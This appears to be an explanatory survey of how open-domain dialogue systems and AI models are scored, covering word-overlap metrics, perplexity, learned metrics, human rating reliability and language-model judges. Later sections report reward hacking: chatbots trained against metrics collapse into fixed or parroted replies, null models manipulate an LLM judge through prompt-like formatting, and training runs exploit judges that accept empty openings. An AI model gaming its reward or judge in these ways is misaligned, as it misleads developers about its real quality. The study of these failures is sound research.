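# Why open-domain dialogue metrics kept failing, and what that predicts for helpfulness ratings

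## Chatbots, assistants and how their answers are scored

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people. Some chatbots have a definite job, such as booking a restaurant table. Others exist only to converse, and researchers call conversation with no fixed task or topic open-domain dialogue. Around 2015, research groups began building open-domain chatbots from neural networks and needed a way to tell whether a new system was better than the last. They used automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score a reply, and they paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to rate replies by hand. Over the following decade, developers could raise some scores without improving the conversation, the scores often failed to distinguish one good system from another, and the ratings depended on who gave them.

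AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini came out of the same line of research, but people use them for much more, such as explaining a contract, writing code or talking through a decision. Their developers train and rank them partly on human ratings. For a helpfulness rating, a person judges how useful an answer is, and for a harmlessness rating, how much harm it could do. These ratings only partly resemble the old chatbot ratings, so it is an open question how much of the chatbot record applies to them.

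### Why a conversation has no single right reply

Developers can score a dialogue system built for a specific task by counting how often it succeeds, such as how often a restaurant system books the right table. Open-domain dialogue has no comparable successes to count. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) traces the difficulty to the one-to-many problem, in which a single point in a conversation allows far too many valid replies for anyone to list in advance.

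Early researchers borrowed their metrics from machine translation, where comparing output with one or a few correct answers works fairly well. They took a real conversation, kept the next thing a person had said as the reference reply, and measured how closely the system's reply matched it. Metrics that count the words or word sequences the two replies share are called word-overlap metrics. The best known, BLEU, computes what share of the system's words, word pairs, triples and quadruples also occur in the reference, combines those shares into one number, and lowers it for replies that are too short.

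Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example of what goes wrong. Someone asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. In the reference reply, the first speaker rejects the idea: "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The system's reply accepts it: "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Most people would find either reply sensible, but BLEU gives the system zero because the two have no words in common. A reply such as "Yes, I love that stuff, let's do something quiet" would score far better because it repeats six of the reference's nine words, even though it contradicts the reference and is a rather odd answer to John.

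Adding more reference replies helps somewhat, but no practical collection covers everything a person might reasonably say. Later researchers therefore turned to learned metrics, which are models that predict how good a reply is. Many of these score the reply against the conversation so far, without using a reference reply.

The same difficulty applies to much of what assistants do. A program can check the product of two numbers because there is only one right answer. But a request for advice on a difficult letter to a landlord has many good answers and many more mediocre ones, and we could not tell them apart by comparing them with any stored reference.

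### How researchers test a metric

A metric is only worth using if its scores track something people care about, so researchers usually check whether the scores correlate with human judgements. They have people rate a set of replies, compute the metric's score for each one, and check whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only the rank orders. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation of the kind they measure.

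Liu and colleagues followed this procedure with 25 volunteers from a computer science department. The replies came from two sources, casual exchanges on Twitter and technical help for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Each volunteer judged 100 replies per source, five for each of 20 conversations: one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, three from different chatbot systems, and one written by a person. They scored each reply from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). Such large differences in quality make replies easier for a metric to tell apart. The researchers also split the volunteers at random into two halves and correlated their scores to get a rough estimate of how well a perfect metric could do. The halves correlated at about 0.95, and the researchers found that no metric came close to that.

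This kind of correlation treats the human scores as the standard, so even a good metric will correlate poorly with them if they are noisy. A low correlation may also mean that the metric measures a different quality from the one the raters judged, as Mehri and colleagues point out. A fluency score, for example, need not match a rating of how interesting a reply is. They recommend asking raters about narrower qualities and comparing each metric with ratings of the quality it is supposed to measure.

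Evaluations also differ in what they score. Turn-level evaluation scores a single reply, given the conversation before it. Dialogue-level evaluation scores a whole conversation, and can detect faults that no single reply contains, such as a chatbot contradicting what it said ten turns earlier or failing to recover from a mistake. At the system level, researchers average scores over many replies or conversations to get one figure for each chatbot, then rank the chatbots.

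Results at one level don't necessarily hold at another. If a metric's errors on individual replies are large but random, they largely cancel when averaged over a thousand replies, and the metric may rank systems quite well. If the metric favours long replies, averaging doesn't remove the bias, and the system with the longest replies gains at every level. System-level correlations are also weak evidence because each system contributes only one data point. In a study of eight chatbots, two terrible ones can produce a high correlation by themselves. The metric may still be useless for comparing the best two, which is the comparison researchers usually care about. A measure has reached saturation when it no longer separates the best systems from one another.

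### How people rate an assistant's answers

The usual way to collect a helpfulness rating today is a pairwise comparison. A rater sees a prompt (the user's request and any earlier conversation) with two answers below it. The answers may come from two assistants, two versions of one assistant, or one model that answered twice. The rater follows written instructions on what to look for, such as whether an answer does what the user asked, is accurate and is clear, and then picks the better one. Some projects also allow a tie or ask how much better the winner is. Careful projects shuffle which answer appears first, because people can favour a position on the screen.

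Harmlessness ratings can use the same screen with different prompts and instructions. The prompts include requests for something dangerous, hateful or illegal, and the rater picks the answer that could do less harm. Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings can favor different answers. If a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a flat refusal looks safe to one rater and useless to another, while a full answer may protect the user or help someone with bad intentions. The rater's choice in such a case depends heavily on the instructions.

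Alternatively, raters see one answer at a time and score it on a scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. They can then record that both answers were bad, which a forced choice hides. But people use scales differently, so one rater's 60 may be another's 80. A choice between two answers avoids that problem.

A project's rater pool is the group from which it takes its raters. The pool may consist of crowdworkers, students, paid specialists such as doctors or programmers, or the product's own users. A chat service, for example, occasionally shows its users two answers side by side.

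Developers use the resulting data to measure models and to train them. For measurement, a laboratory compares its new model with the old one and reports how often raters preferred the new one, or a public website collects votes from visitors and publishes a leaderboard that ranks many models. For training, *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score answers no person has read. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers get high scores.

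Errors in the ratings affect leaderboards and training differently. If raters slightly favour confident wording, a leaderboard will overstate the quality of confident models by a fixed and probably modest amount. In training, the assistant is rewarded each time it sounds more confident, over a very large number of answers, and may end up sounding far more confident than anything the raters originally saw.

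### From choices to scores

A pile of pairwise choices isn't yet a ranking, still less a reward. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a score, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the two scores. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

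where exp is the exponential function. With equal scores each side wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, an analyst looks for the scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Leaderboards give each assistant one score. Many scale the scores like chess ratings, so that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. A lead of 100 points then means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51.4%, which takes a great many votes to distinguish from 50%.

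In RLHF the score belongs to a particular answer to a particular prompt, and the reward model computes it. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. For each pair in the data, training lowers the quantity

−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)))) ]

which is large when the reward model prefers the answer that the rater rejected, and close to zero when it strongly prefers the one the rater chose. The assistant then trains to raise its average reward, normally minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable for answers somewhat like those that raters compared. A popular variant, direct preference optimization or DPO, applies the same formula to the assistant itself and dispenses with the separate reward model.

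The formula makes the strong assumption that everything can be placed on a single scale from worse to better. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, the model implies that A beats C nine times in ten, even if no one has compared them. Real preferences need not follow this pattern. A may beat B on detail and B may beat C on tone, but C may still beat A because it is short.

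It also treats raters as interchangeable. Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Now suppose every rater is nearly indifferent and picks A six times in ten. Both cases produce the same total choices, and therefore the same scores, though in the first a large minority gets an answer it dislikes. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly complain that a single reward number doesn't show whether a judgement was contested. More elaborate versions of the model can give each rater separate parameters, but these need many ratings from each person.

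### Agreement between raters

If two people rate the same answers differently, at least one person's ratings are a poor guide to the answers in general. Researchers therefore report inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters judged the same way.

Percentages mislead because people can agree by luck. Two raters who toss coins over every pair of answers will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

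kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if the raters had assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own overall proportions of each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

For example, two raters might compare the same 100 pairs of answers, each picking the left-hand answer 50 times and the right-hand one 50 times, and agree on 70 pairs. By chance they would both pick left 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both pick right another 25%, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. When both raters split their choices evenly between two options, kappa is always twice the proportion of agreement minus one, so 65% agreement gives 0.30 and 80% gives 0.60.

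Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score more when one verdict is rare, as is often the case with harm. Suppose two raters each flag 10 answers in 100 as harmful, but only five of those are the same answers. They agree on 90 of the 100, but they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Kappa in this form handles two raters and treats all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. Its formula is

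alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement that occurred and *D*ₑ the disagreement to expect by chance from the pooled ratings. Alpha works with any number of raters and copes with gaps where some raters skipped some items, which is the normal state of crowdworker data. The analyst also chooses how to count disagreement, so that on a five-point scale a 1 against a 5 can weigh more than a 4 against a 5. For the two raters who agreed on 70 of 100 evenly split choices, alpha also comes to about 0.40.

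Whether 0.40 is bad depends on why the raters disagree. If every pair has a truly better answer, and each rater independently finds it 82% of the time, two raters will agree on about 70% of pairs. Adding raters would then help, because a majority vote of three would be right about 91% of the time. If the raters disagree because they want different things, a vote only shows which preference is more common in the rater pool.

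One person's judgements of the same item can also vary widely between occasions, which is known as poor test-retest consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated items in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of AI conversations, and found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This rater is an extreme example, because the researchers selected cases where scores had shifted by at least 15 points. They interpret this as a sign that the person had no real opinion about the greeting and gave a number because the form required one.

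### Reliability and validity

Agreement and test-retest consistency are both forms of reliability, and they show whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. Validity is the separate question of whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and one answer is friendly and fluent but wrong, while another is curt but right. Ten raters with no medical training all choose the first, and all choose it again a month later, so their agreement and consistency are perfect. Their ratings are an excellent measure of which answer people like on reading it, but they give the wrong result as a measure of which answer helps the user. Hiring another ten raters from the same pool won't reveal the mistake.

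Validity failures can be harder to notice. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to a second and practical to a third. Each may apply their own reading consistently for months, so all three would pass a consistency check, even though the average of their scores mixes three different qualities under one label. To detect this, a researcher has to interview raters about how they understood the question, or test statistically whether groups of raters respond differently to the same items.

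Unreliable ratings limit validity, since a score that is mostly noise cannot track anything closely. But high agreement cannot establish validity without outside evidence of what the score is meant to reflect. Mehri and colleagues give the example of tutoring systems, where researchers test students before and after a session to measure how much they learned. For a general assistant, the equivalent would be whether the user's code ran, whether their decision turned out well, or whether they understood the subject better afterwards. Such outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, which is a large part of why developers ask for ratings instead.

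### Human preference data in 2026

Human ratings are no longer the only training signal, and for some tasks they are not the main one. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. For other tasks, they can use human preferences, written rubrics, or feedback from another AI model. A rubric lists criteria that an answer should meet, such as naming the relevant drug interaction or recommending a doctor, and a grader, now often an AI model, checks the answer against it.

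The large laboratories still collect human judgements. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last meaning attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It also states that the later stages of training aim to produce an assistant that behaves according to Claude's constitution, a written statement of values, so the workers' preferences are evidently not the only standard. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, along with data for reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving.

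OpenAI's documents describe the use of both preferences and automatic checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the component that chooses which model handles a user's request learns continuously from how often users prefer its responses, when they switch models, and measured correctness. In July 2026, OpenAI listed information from users and human trainers among the training data for GPT-5.6, a broad category that could include ratings. The descriptions from all three companies show that human judgement is still used, but they are too brief to show how much of an assistant's behaviour it accounts for.

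*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, and cites work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with a preference-based reward model. Some researchers also use rubrics to generate artificial preference data, and others use human preferences to train a model that writes rubrics. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference data may matter less as these alternatives spread, but think it is still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

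Rubrics can also be checked against human judgement, as BLEU was. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) measures how often rubrics for long, assistant-written research reports favour the report that people preferred. General-purpose rubrics written by people did little better than chance. Rubrics that a model wrote for each request, after training on human preferences, matched people's choice in about 65% of pairs. Most of the gain came from the human preferences, and adding a format check and an AI model's judgement of rubric quality to the training improved accuracy only slightly.

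## Automatic scores for chatbots and how they broke down

Researchers wanted automatic scores mainly to save time and money. A group building a chatbot may train hundreds of versions and can't pay people to rate them all, but it can run a formula on every version overnight. The formulas researchers tried from about 2015 onwards all had some evidence in their favour, and they failed for different reasons. A score that fails because it relies on a single reference reply needs a different fix from one that fails when developers train a chatbot to raise it.

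### Word overlap

BLEU had earned its reputation in machine translation. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, quote a correlation of 0.99 between its scores and human judgements across five translation systems. Dialogue researchers adopted it with little testing of their own. The usual version is

BLEU-4 = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of matching words, pairs, triples and quadruples, and *b* is normally 1 but drops when the system's text is shorter than the reference. Take the odd answer to John's suggestion of a movie, "Yes, I love that stuff, let's do something quiet." Six of its nine words match the reference, as do four of its eight pairs, three of its seven triples and two of its six quadruples. The score is therefore (6/9 × 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6)^(1/4), or 0.47, which would be very good for a translation.

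BLEU-4 multiplies the four shares, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Two short replies rarely have four consecutive words in common, so researchers usually add a tiny constant to avoid zero scores. In the data Liu and colleagues collected, only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth.

The researchers dropped two of their 25 volunteers because they agreed poorly with the rest (kappa below 0.2). The median kappa was about 0.55. The table gives Spearman correlations with the remaining 23 volunteers' ratings of the 100 replies from each source.

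| Score | Twitter | Twitter, speaker labels removed | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (single words and pairs only) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | – | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | – | 0.96 |

The middle column comes from Lowe and colleagues, who noticed that every utterance in the Twitter data began with a leftover speaker label. These labels created matches between replies that otherwise had little in common. With 100 replies, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.2 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and without the labels, none of the word-overlap scores had a correlation that high. On a new set of 4,104 rated Twitter replies, the correlation was 0.04 for BLEU-2 and 0.05 for BLEU-4. These results suggest that even the weak correlation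 the original paper reported on Twitter was overstated.

Word vectors were an attempt to match meaning instead of spelling. Each word gets a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so related words have similar lists. The metric averages the lists for the chatbot's reply and for the reference reply, then compares the two averages. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a Twitter user wrote that they had never felt sadder. The reply "i'm just so happy for you" scored well, probably because the list for "happy" is close to the one for "welcome", a word in the reference. Yet the same metrics had clearly separated newer chatbots from older ones on both datasets, and a researcher who saw only that result could easily have concluded that they measured quality.

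A contest in 2018 exposed another weakness. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe how 23 teams entered chatbots that had to make small talk in the role of an invented person with a short profile. One of the automatic scores was F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of the chatbot's words that occur in the real reply, and recall is the share of the real reply's words that occur in the chatbot's. Word order makes no difference. The best entry, from the company Hugging Face, scored 19.5 out of 100. The organisers then found that a program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6. They had made that reply from several frequent words in the training data.

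If the real reply has eleven words and shares two of them with the nine-word nonsense sentence, precision is 2/9, recall is 2/11 and F1 is 0.20. A good chatbot will rarely guess the particular hobby or pet that a person mentioned, so much of its F1 also comes from words like "i" and "you".

ConvAI2 also used hits@1, which measured how often a system picked the real reply out of 20 candidates, rather than counting words. The other 19 were random replies. Hugging Face's entry got 80.7% right. The organisers then added the other speaker's last message as a candidate. People almost never repeat a message straight back, but most systems' scores fell, probably because they had learned to favour any candidate that shared words with the last message. Lost in Conversation, which came first when people chatted with the finalists, got only 17.1% on hits@1.

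### Perplexity

Perplexity does not involve the chatbot's replies at all. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. A researcher can therefore take a real conversation and check how much probability the model gave to the words a person actually used. For a reply of *m* words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*m*) × Σ log P(word *i*, given everything before it) )

and lower is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16, roughly what Hugging Face's entry achieved at ConvAI2. Unlike BLEU, perplexity allows for many good replies, because a model can spread its probability over them and still give the real one a fair share.

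Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, made the case for perplexity much stronger. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Google's researchers asked raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two percentages. Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in this human score. The best version scored 72%, compared with 86% for people. The researchers suggested that better perplexity alone might close the gap, which would have made human ratings largely unnecessary during development.

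However, all those versions of Meena turned probabilities into words in the same way. This step, called decoding, can pick the most likely word each time, draw words at random, or search for likely sequences. When the researchers tuned the decoding and added a filter for bad replies, human raters' score for Meena rose from 72% to 79%, though neither change improves the underlying model's predictions.

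*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) reports that two models with the same perplexity can give vastly different results under different decoding methods. The paper introduced BlenderBot, which raters found more engaging than Meena in 75% of comparisons. Much of the difference between decoding methods came from reply length. Raters found short replies dull and thought a bot that gave very long ones was waffling. Searching for likely sequences tends to produce short replies, so the researchers set a minimum length.

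Perplexity is also calculated from predictions of one word at a time. Dinan and colleagues concluded from the ConvAI2 contest that it doesn't measure how often a chatbot repeats or contradicts itself, or whether it asks enough questions. Hugging Face's entry had the lowest perplexity (16.3, with the next best at 29.0) but came second with human judges. Some chatbots have no perplexity because they select stored replies and never assign probabilities to words.

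The Meena result may well be right within its limits. A developer who changes only a model's size or training can probably use perplexity to choose between versions. Perplexity is much less useful for comparing models from two laboratories, because those models may differ in decoding and even in how they divide text into words.

### ADEM and learning from ratings

If no formula matched human ratings, a model could perhaps learn to predict them. Lowe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the study of BLEU, called their attempt ADEM, for automatic dialogue evaluation model. It computes

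score = (**c**ᵀ*M***ŷ** + **r**ᵀ*N***ŷ** − α) / β

where **c**, **r** and **ŷ** are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from the conversation, the reference reply and the system's reply. The first term is large when the reply suits the conversation, and the second when it resembles the reference. Training adjusts the tables of numbers *M* and *N* to reduce the squared difference between ADEM's score and a person's rating. The constants α and β put the initial scores in the range from 1 to 5.

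The researchers paid crowdworkers to rate 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. The replies came from three chatbots and from other crowdworkers, and most received only one rating. They trained ADEM on 2,872 of these replies. On 616 held-out replies, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the ratings, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. ADEM also ranked the four sources of replies in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.95, though that was calculated from only four points. The paper won a best paper award at a leading conference on language processing.

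The paper itself contained evidence that ADEM might fail on new chatbots. The researchers retrained ADEM several times, each time leaving out one source of replies and then testing on that source alone. The correlation with human ratings averaged about 0.15, and for one chatbot it was 0.03. Some drop was inevitable, since replies from a single source vary less in quality. But this test comes closest to how developers would use the metric, because they need scores for a new chatbot that no one has rated.

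*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested ADEM on real Twitter replies that had each averaged at least 4 out of 5 with human raters. ADEM gave these replies an average of 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. The average stayed at 2.75 when the word order was reversed, and rose to 3.03 when the conversation itself was used as the reply.

Reversing the replies changed individual scores more than the averages show. The reversed replies' scores correlated at only 0.52 with the originals', but they weren't reliably lower, and the reversed version scored higher than the original 49% of the time. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the real one 87% of the time. The researchers also searched 470,000 customer service tweets exhaustively for the reply ADEM would score highest in each conversation. ADEM scored these replies 3.93 on average, while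 people gave a sample of 250 top-scoring replies an average of 1.9.

Sai and colleagues blame the bunching of ADEM's scores on its formula, which they argue pushes the lists of numbers representing different replies close together. Lowe and colleagues had already offered a simpler explanation. Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, so a model that can't tell good replies from bad ones does best by guessing near the average. Both explanations may be true, and the second would apply to any metric trained with squared error on noisy ratings.

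In a retrospective on ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers reassess their published work, one of ADEM's authors described a result the team had left out of the paper. Before publication, they had run ADEM on the replies from the 2016 study of BLEU and found no correlation with the human ratings. They had expected this for the Ubuntu conversations, but not for the Twitter ones, since ADEM had trained on Twitter data. They attributed it to differences in how they had collected the data and in who had rated the replies: computer science students had rated the earlier ones, and crowdworkers the new ones. The author now thinks the result should have been a red flag.

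The replies differed as well as the raters, so the result doesn't show that students and crowdworkers disagreed about what makes a good reply. Either way, ADEM had learned something particular to one dataset. According to the retrospective, part of this was that short replies tended to be good in the training data, because low-paid crowdworkers had written the human replies as briefly as they could. The team tried to correct for this by giving longer replies more weight, but a student later tested ADEM on 84 handmade replies and found that short ones averaged 3.5 whether or not they were relevant. Long relevant replies averaged 3.1, and replies the student classed as trash averaged 2.9. As far as the retrospective's author knew, no one had ever used ADEM to evaluate a chatbot.

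### Chatbots that trained on the metrics

Later learned metrics mostly did without human ratings and reference replies, so they were not limited to a few thousand ratings or a single reference. For instance, a model can learn to distinguish the real next message in a conversation from a random one, and researchers can collect millions of such examples for free. The metric USR combines a model of this kind with a second that hides words in the reply and checks how predictable they are. Several of these metrics correlated quite well with human judgements.

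Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, tested what would happen if a chatbot learned to please them. They started with BlenderBot and repeated a short loop:

1. BlenderBot reads a conversation and writes a reply.
2. The metric scores the reply.
3. The training program uses the score as a reward, and makes replies that earned more than expected more likely in future.

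The metric has the same role in this loop as a reward model in RLHF. Each run had 15 rounds of 500 updates. The researchers did ten runs for each metric and dataset, kept the one with the highest score, and looked at what the chatbot had learned to say.

In every case, it had stopped conversing. Sometimes it copied what the other person had said with small changes, sometimes it gave everyone the same reply, and sometimes it filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. The table shows average scores on PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between people playing invented characters. Each metric has its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

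| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | People's replies | BlenderBot before training | Strategy after training | Copying the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, real or random reply | 0.61 | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.977 (fixed) | 0.925 |
| USR, hidden words | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.852 (fixed) | 0.794 |
| USR, combined | 0.59 | 7.51 | 6.80 | 7.54 (parrot) | 8.93 |
| ATT | −0.10 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.813 (fixed) | 0.0001 |
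| MAUDE | 0.36 | 0.951 | 0.844 | 0.933 (fixed) | 0.898 |
| BlenderBot's own probabilities | 0.27 | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.250 (fixed) | 0.223 |

The degenerate strategy outscored people on five of the six metrics, and on the sixth, MAUDE, the fixed reply came close. The winning reply for ATT, a metric trained to tell human replies from machine ones, was a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words. For the hidden-words part of USR, the chatbot told everyone it was a stay-at-home mother wondering what to do with her life. For the combined USR score, it answered a complaint about crowded housing with "i've always wanted to move 25 people and 3 toilets", followed by more text from the complaint.

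The correlations in the second column are more worrying. ATT had no useful correlation with human ratings on this dataset, so its collapse is hardly surprising. But the first USR metric had a correlation of 0.61, far higher than BLEU has ever had on conversation, and it still scored one sentence about music higher than people's real replies, whatever the conversation. Researchers had measured the correlation on replies from people and ordinary chatbots. None of those replies came from a search for the metric's weaknesses, so the correlation could be accurate and still reveal nothing about those weaknesses.

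The researchers designed the experiment to find failures. They kept the best-scoring of ten runs, though a developer who trusted the metric would have done the same. Their published algorithm also lacks the penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot that RLHF normally includes. With it, the collapse would probably have been slower or less complete. Deriu and colleagues knew of no remedy at the time.

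### Many metrics, many datasets

By 2021 there were dozens of learned metrics, and their inventors had mostly tested them on different data. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 of them on 10 datasets of rated replies and conversations. Most did best on the data their inventors had originally used. GRADE had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.57 on one of its own datasets and 0.12 on replies to customer service tweets. USR's correlations were 0.41 and 0.44 on its own two datasets, but 0.06 on a set of conversations about daily life. ADEM's ranged from −0.14 to 0.15.

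Part of the explanation is the training data, since a metric trained on small talk may work poorly on technical or factual conversation. But developers also choose a metric's design and settings by checking what works on the data they have, so even a metric that never trains on human ratings can end up fitted to one dataset.

Metrics also tended to do worse on better chatbots. Word-overlap metrics did surprisingly well on replies from simple systems. METEOR, a relative of BLEU that also accepts synonyms, had a correlation of 0.34 on one such dataset and beat most of the learned metrics. Weak chatbots often produce replies full of irrelevant words, which word overlap can catch. On the three datasets with replies from better chatbots, BLEU-4 ranged from −0.05 to 0.08. Learned metrics had trouble with better chatbots too. On conversations with Meena and another strong chatbot, USR and GRADE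 fell to 0.11 and 0.13, and the best metric, DynaEval, reached 0.32. Those conversations were also longer, which many metrics handled badly, so chatbot quality may not fully explain the low scores.

Metrics looked more reliable when scores were averaged over each chatbot, which cancels out random errors. On a set of 20 recent chatbots, a metric called FlowScore had a correlation of only 0.15 with ratings of individual conversations, but 0.91 with the chatbots' average ratings. However, it is hard to know in advance which metric to trust. GRADE, one of the best at judging single replies, had a correlation of −0.67 on the same 20 chatbots. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging all the metrics worked better than any single one on some datasets, but on others one good metric did much better alone.

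In *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*, Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) tested whether automatic metrics agree on which chatbots are best. They trained 1,750 chatbots with different settings, added six publicly available models, and used the metrics to score each system's replies to short conversations, many of them from lessons for learners of English. Crowdworkers had written several reference replies for each conversation. Many of the metrics agreed fairly well across all the systems, but the correlations were much weaker among the top systems. On one set of prompts, 48% of the systems ranked in the top tenth on at least one metric, compared with the 10% expected if the metrics had agreed perfectly.

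This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which metric was wrong, or whether any was right. Correlations also fall when the range is narrower, just as height poorly predicts success among professional basketball players. And the researchers counted a system as top if it was in the best 1% on any metric. That rule includes systems that do very well on one metric and badly on the others, which by itself makes the metrics seem to disagree.

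Still, when a laboratory compares its new chatbot with the best existing one, the choice of metric could decide the result. Khayrallah and colleagues cite studies of machine translation and text simplification that did collect human judgements and found that metrics matched them less well among the better systems. The extra reference replies didn't remove the disagreement, so this weakness is at least partly separate from the one-to-many problem.

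### Language models as judges

Since about 2023, developers have increasingly used large language models to score chatbots. The simplest method is to show a strong model a user's request and two answers, and ask which is better. A benchmark can then report how often a new assistant beats a fixed opponent. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. They also found that models used as judges could favour longer answers, or whichever answer came first.

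A judge of this kind needs no reference reply, so it can rate two different answers as equally good. Its training text is also far broader than ADEM's few thousand tweets. These changes fix most of the problems with BLEU and ADEM, but a system optimised against the judge can still find shortcuts.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, describes a case much like the nonsense sentence at ConvAI2. The researchers built "null models", programs that give the same output whatever the user asks. One of these won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark that uses a language model as judge, even after the benchmark's correction for length. Unlike the ConvAI2 sentence, the output worked by imitating the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about which text to assess. The researchers then refined it by automated search.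 Because this was a deliberate attack, it is poor evidence about how well the same judge rates honest answers.

Shortcuts can also turn up without an attacker. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that only had to decide whether an answer matched a known solution, which should be much easier than rating a conversation. Yet the judges often accepted a lone colon, or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" with nothing after it. The researchers had noticed the problem when a model in training collapsed into producing such openings, much as BlenderBot had settled on its fixed replies. They largely fixed it by training a judge on empty openings marked as wrong, but this fix requires someone to have found the shortcut first. The judges in these studies are also well behind today's models, so the same tricks may fail now.

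Automatic scores are also poor at separating good answers from each other, including when no chatbot is gaming them. In the 2026 work on research reports, even rubrics that a model had learned to write from human preferences matched people's choices only about 65% of the time. Whether 65% is poor depends on how often two people would pick the same report. If they would agree on only 70% of pairs, an automatic judge has little room to improve, because the human ratings themselves are inconsistent.

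## Human ratings of chatbots and why they varied

Researchers gave up on most automatic scores because those scores did not match human ratings, which is a good reason only if the ratings are more trustworthy. Raters at least understood the conversations, but their scores depended on who they were, how the question was worded, whether they saw one reply or a whole conversation, and even which day they worked. Researchers found decent remedies for careless raters and for differences in how harshly people score, but they had much less success establishing what a high score meant.

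### Paid workers and volunteers at ConvAI2

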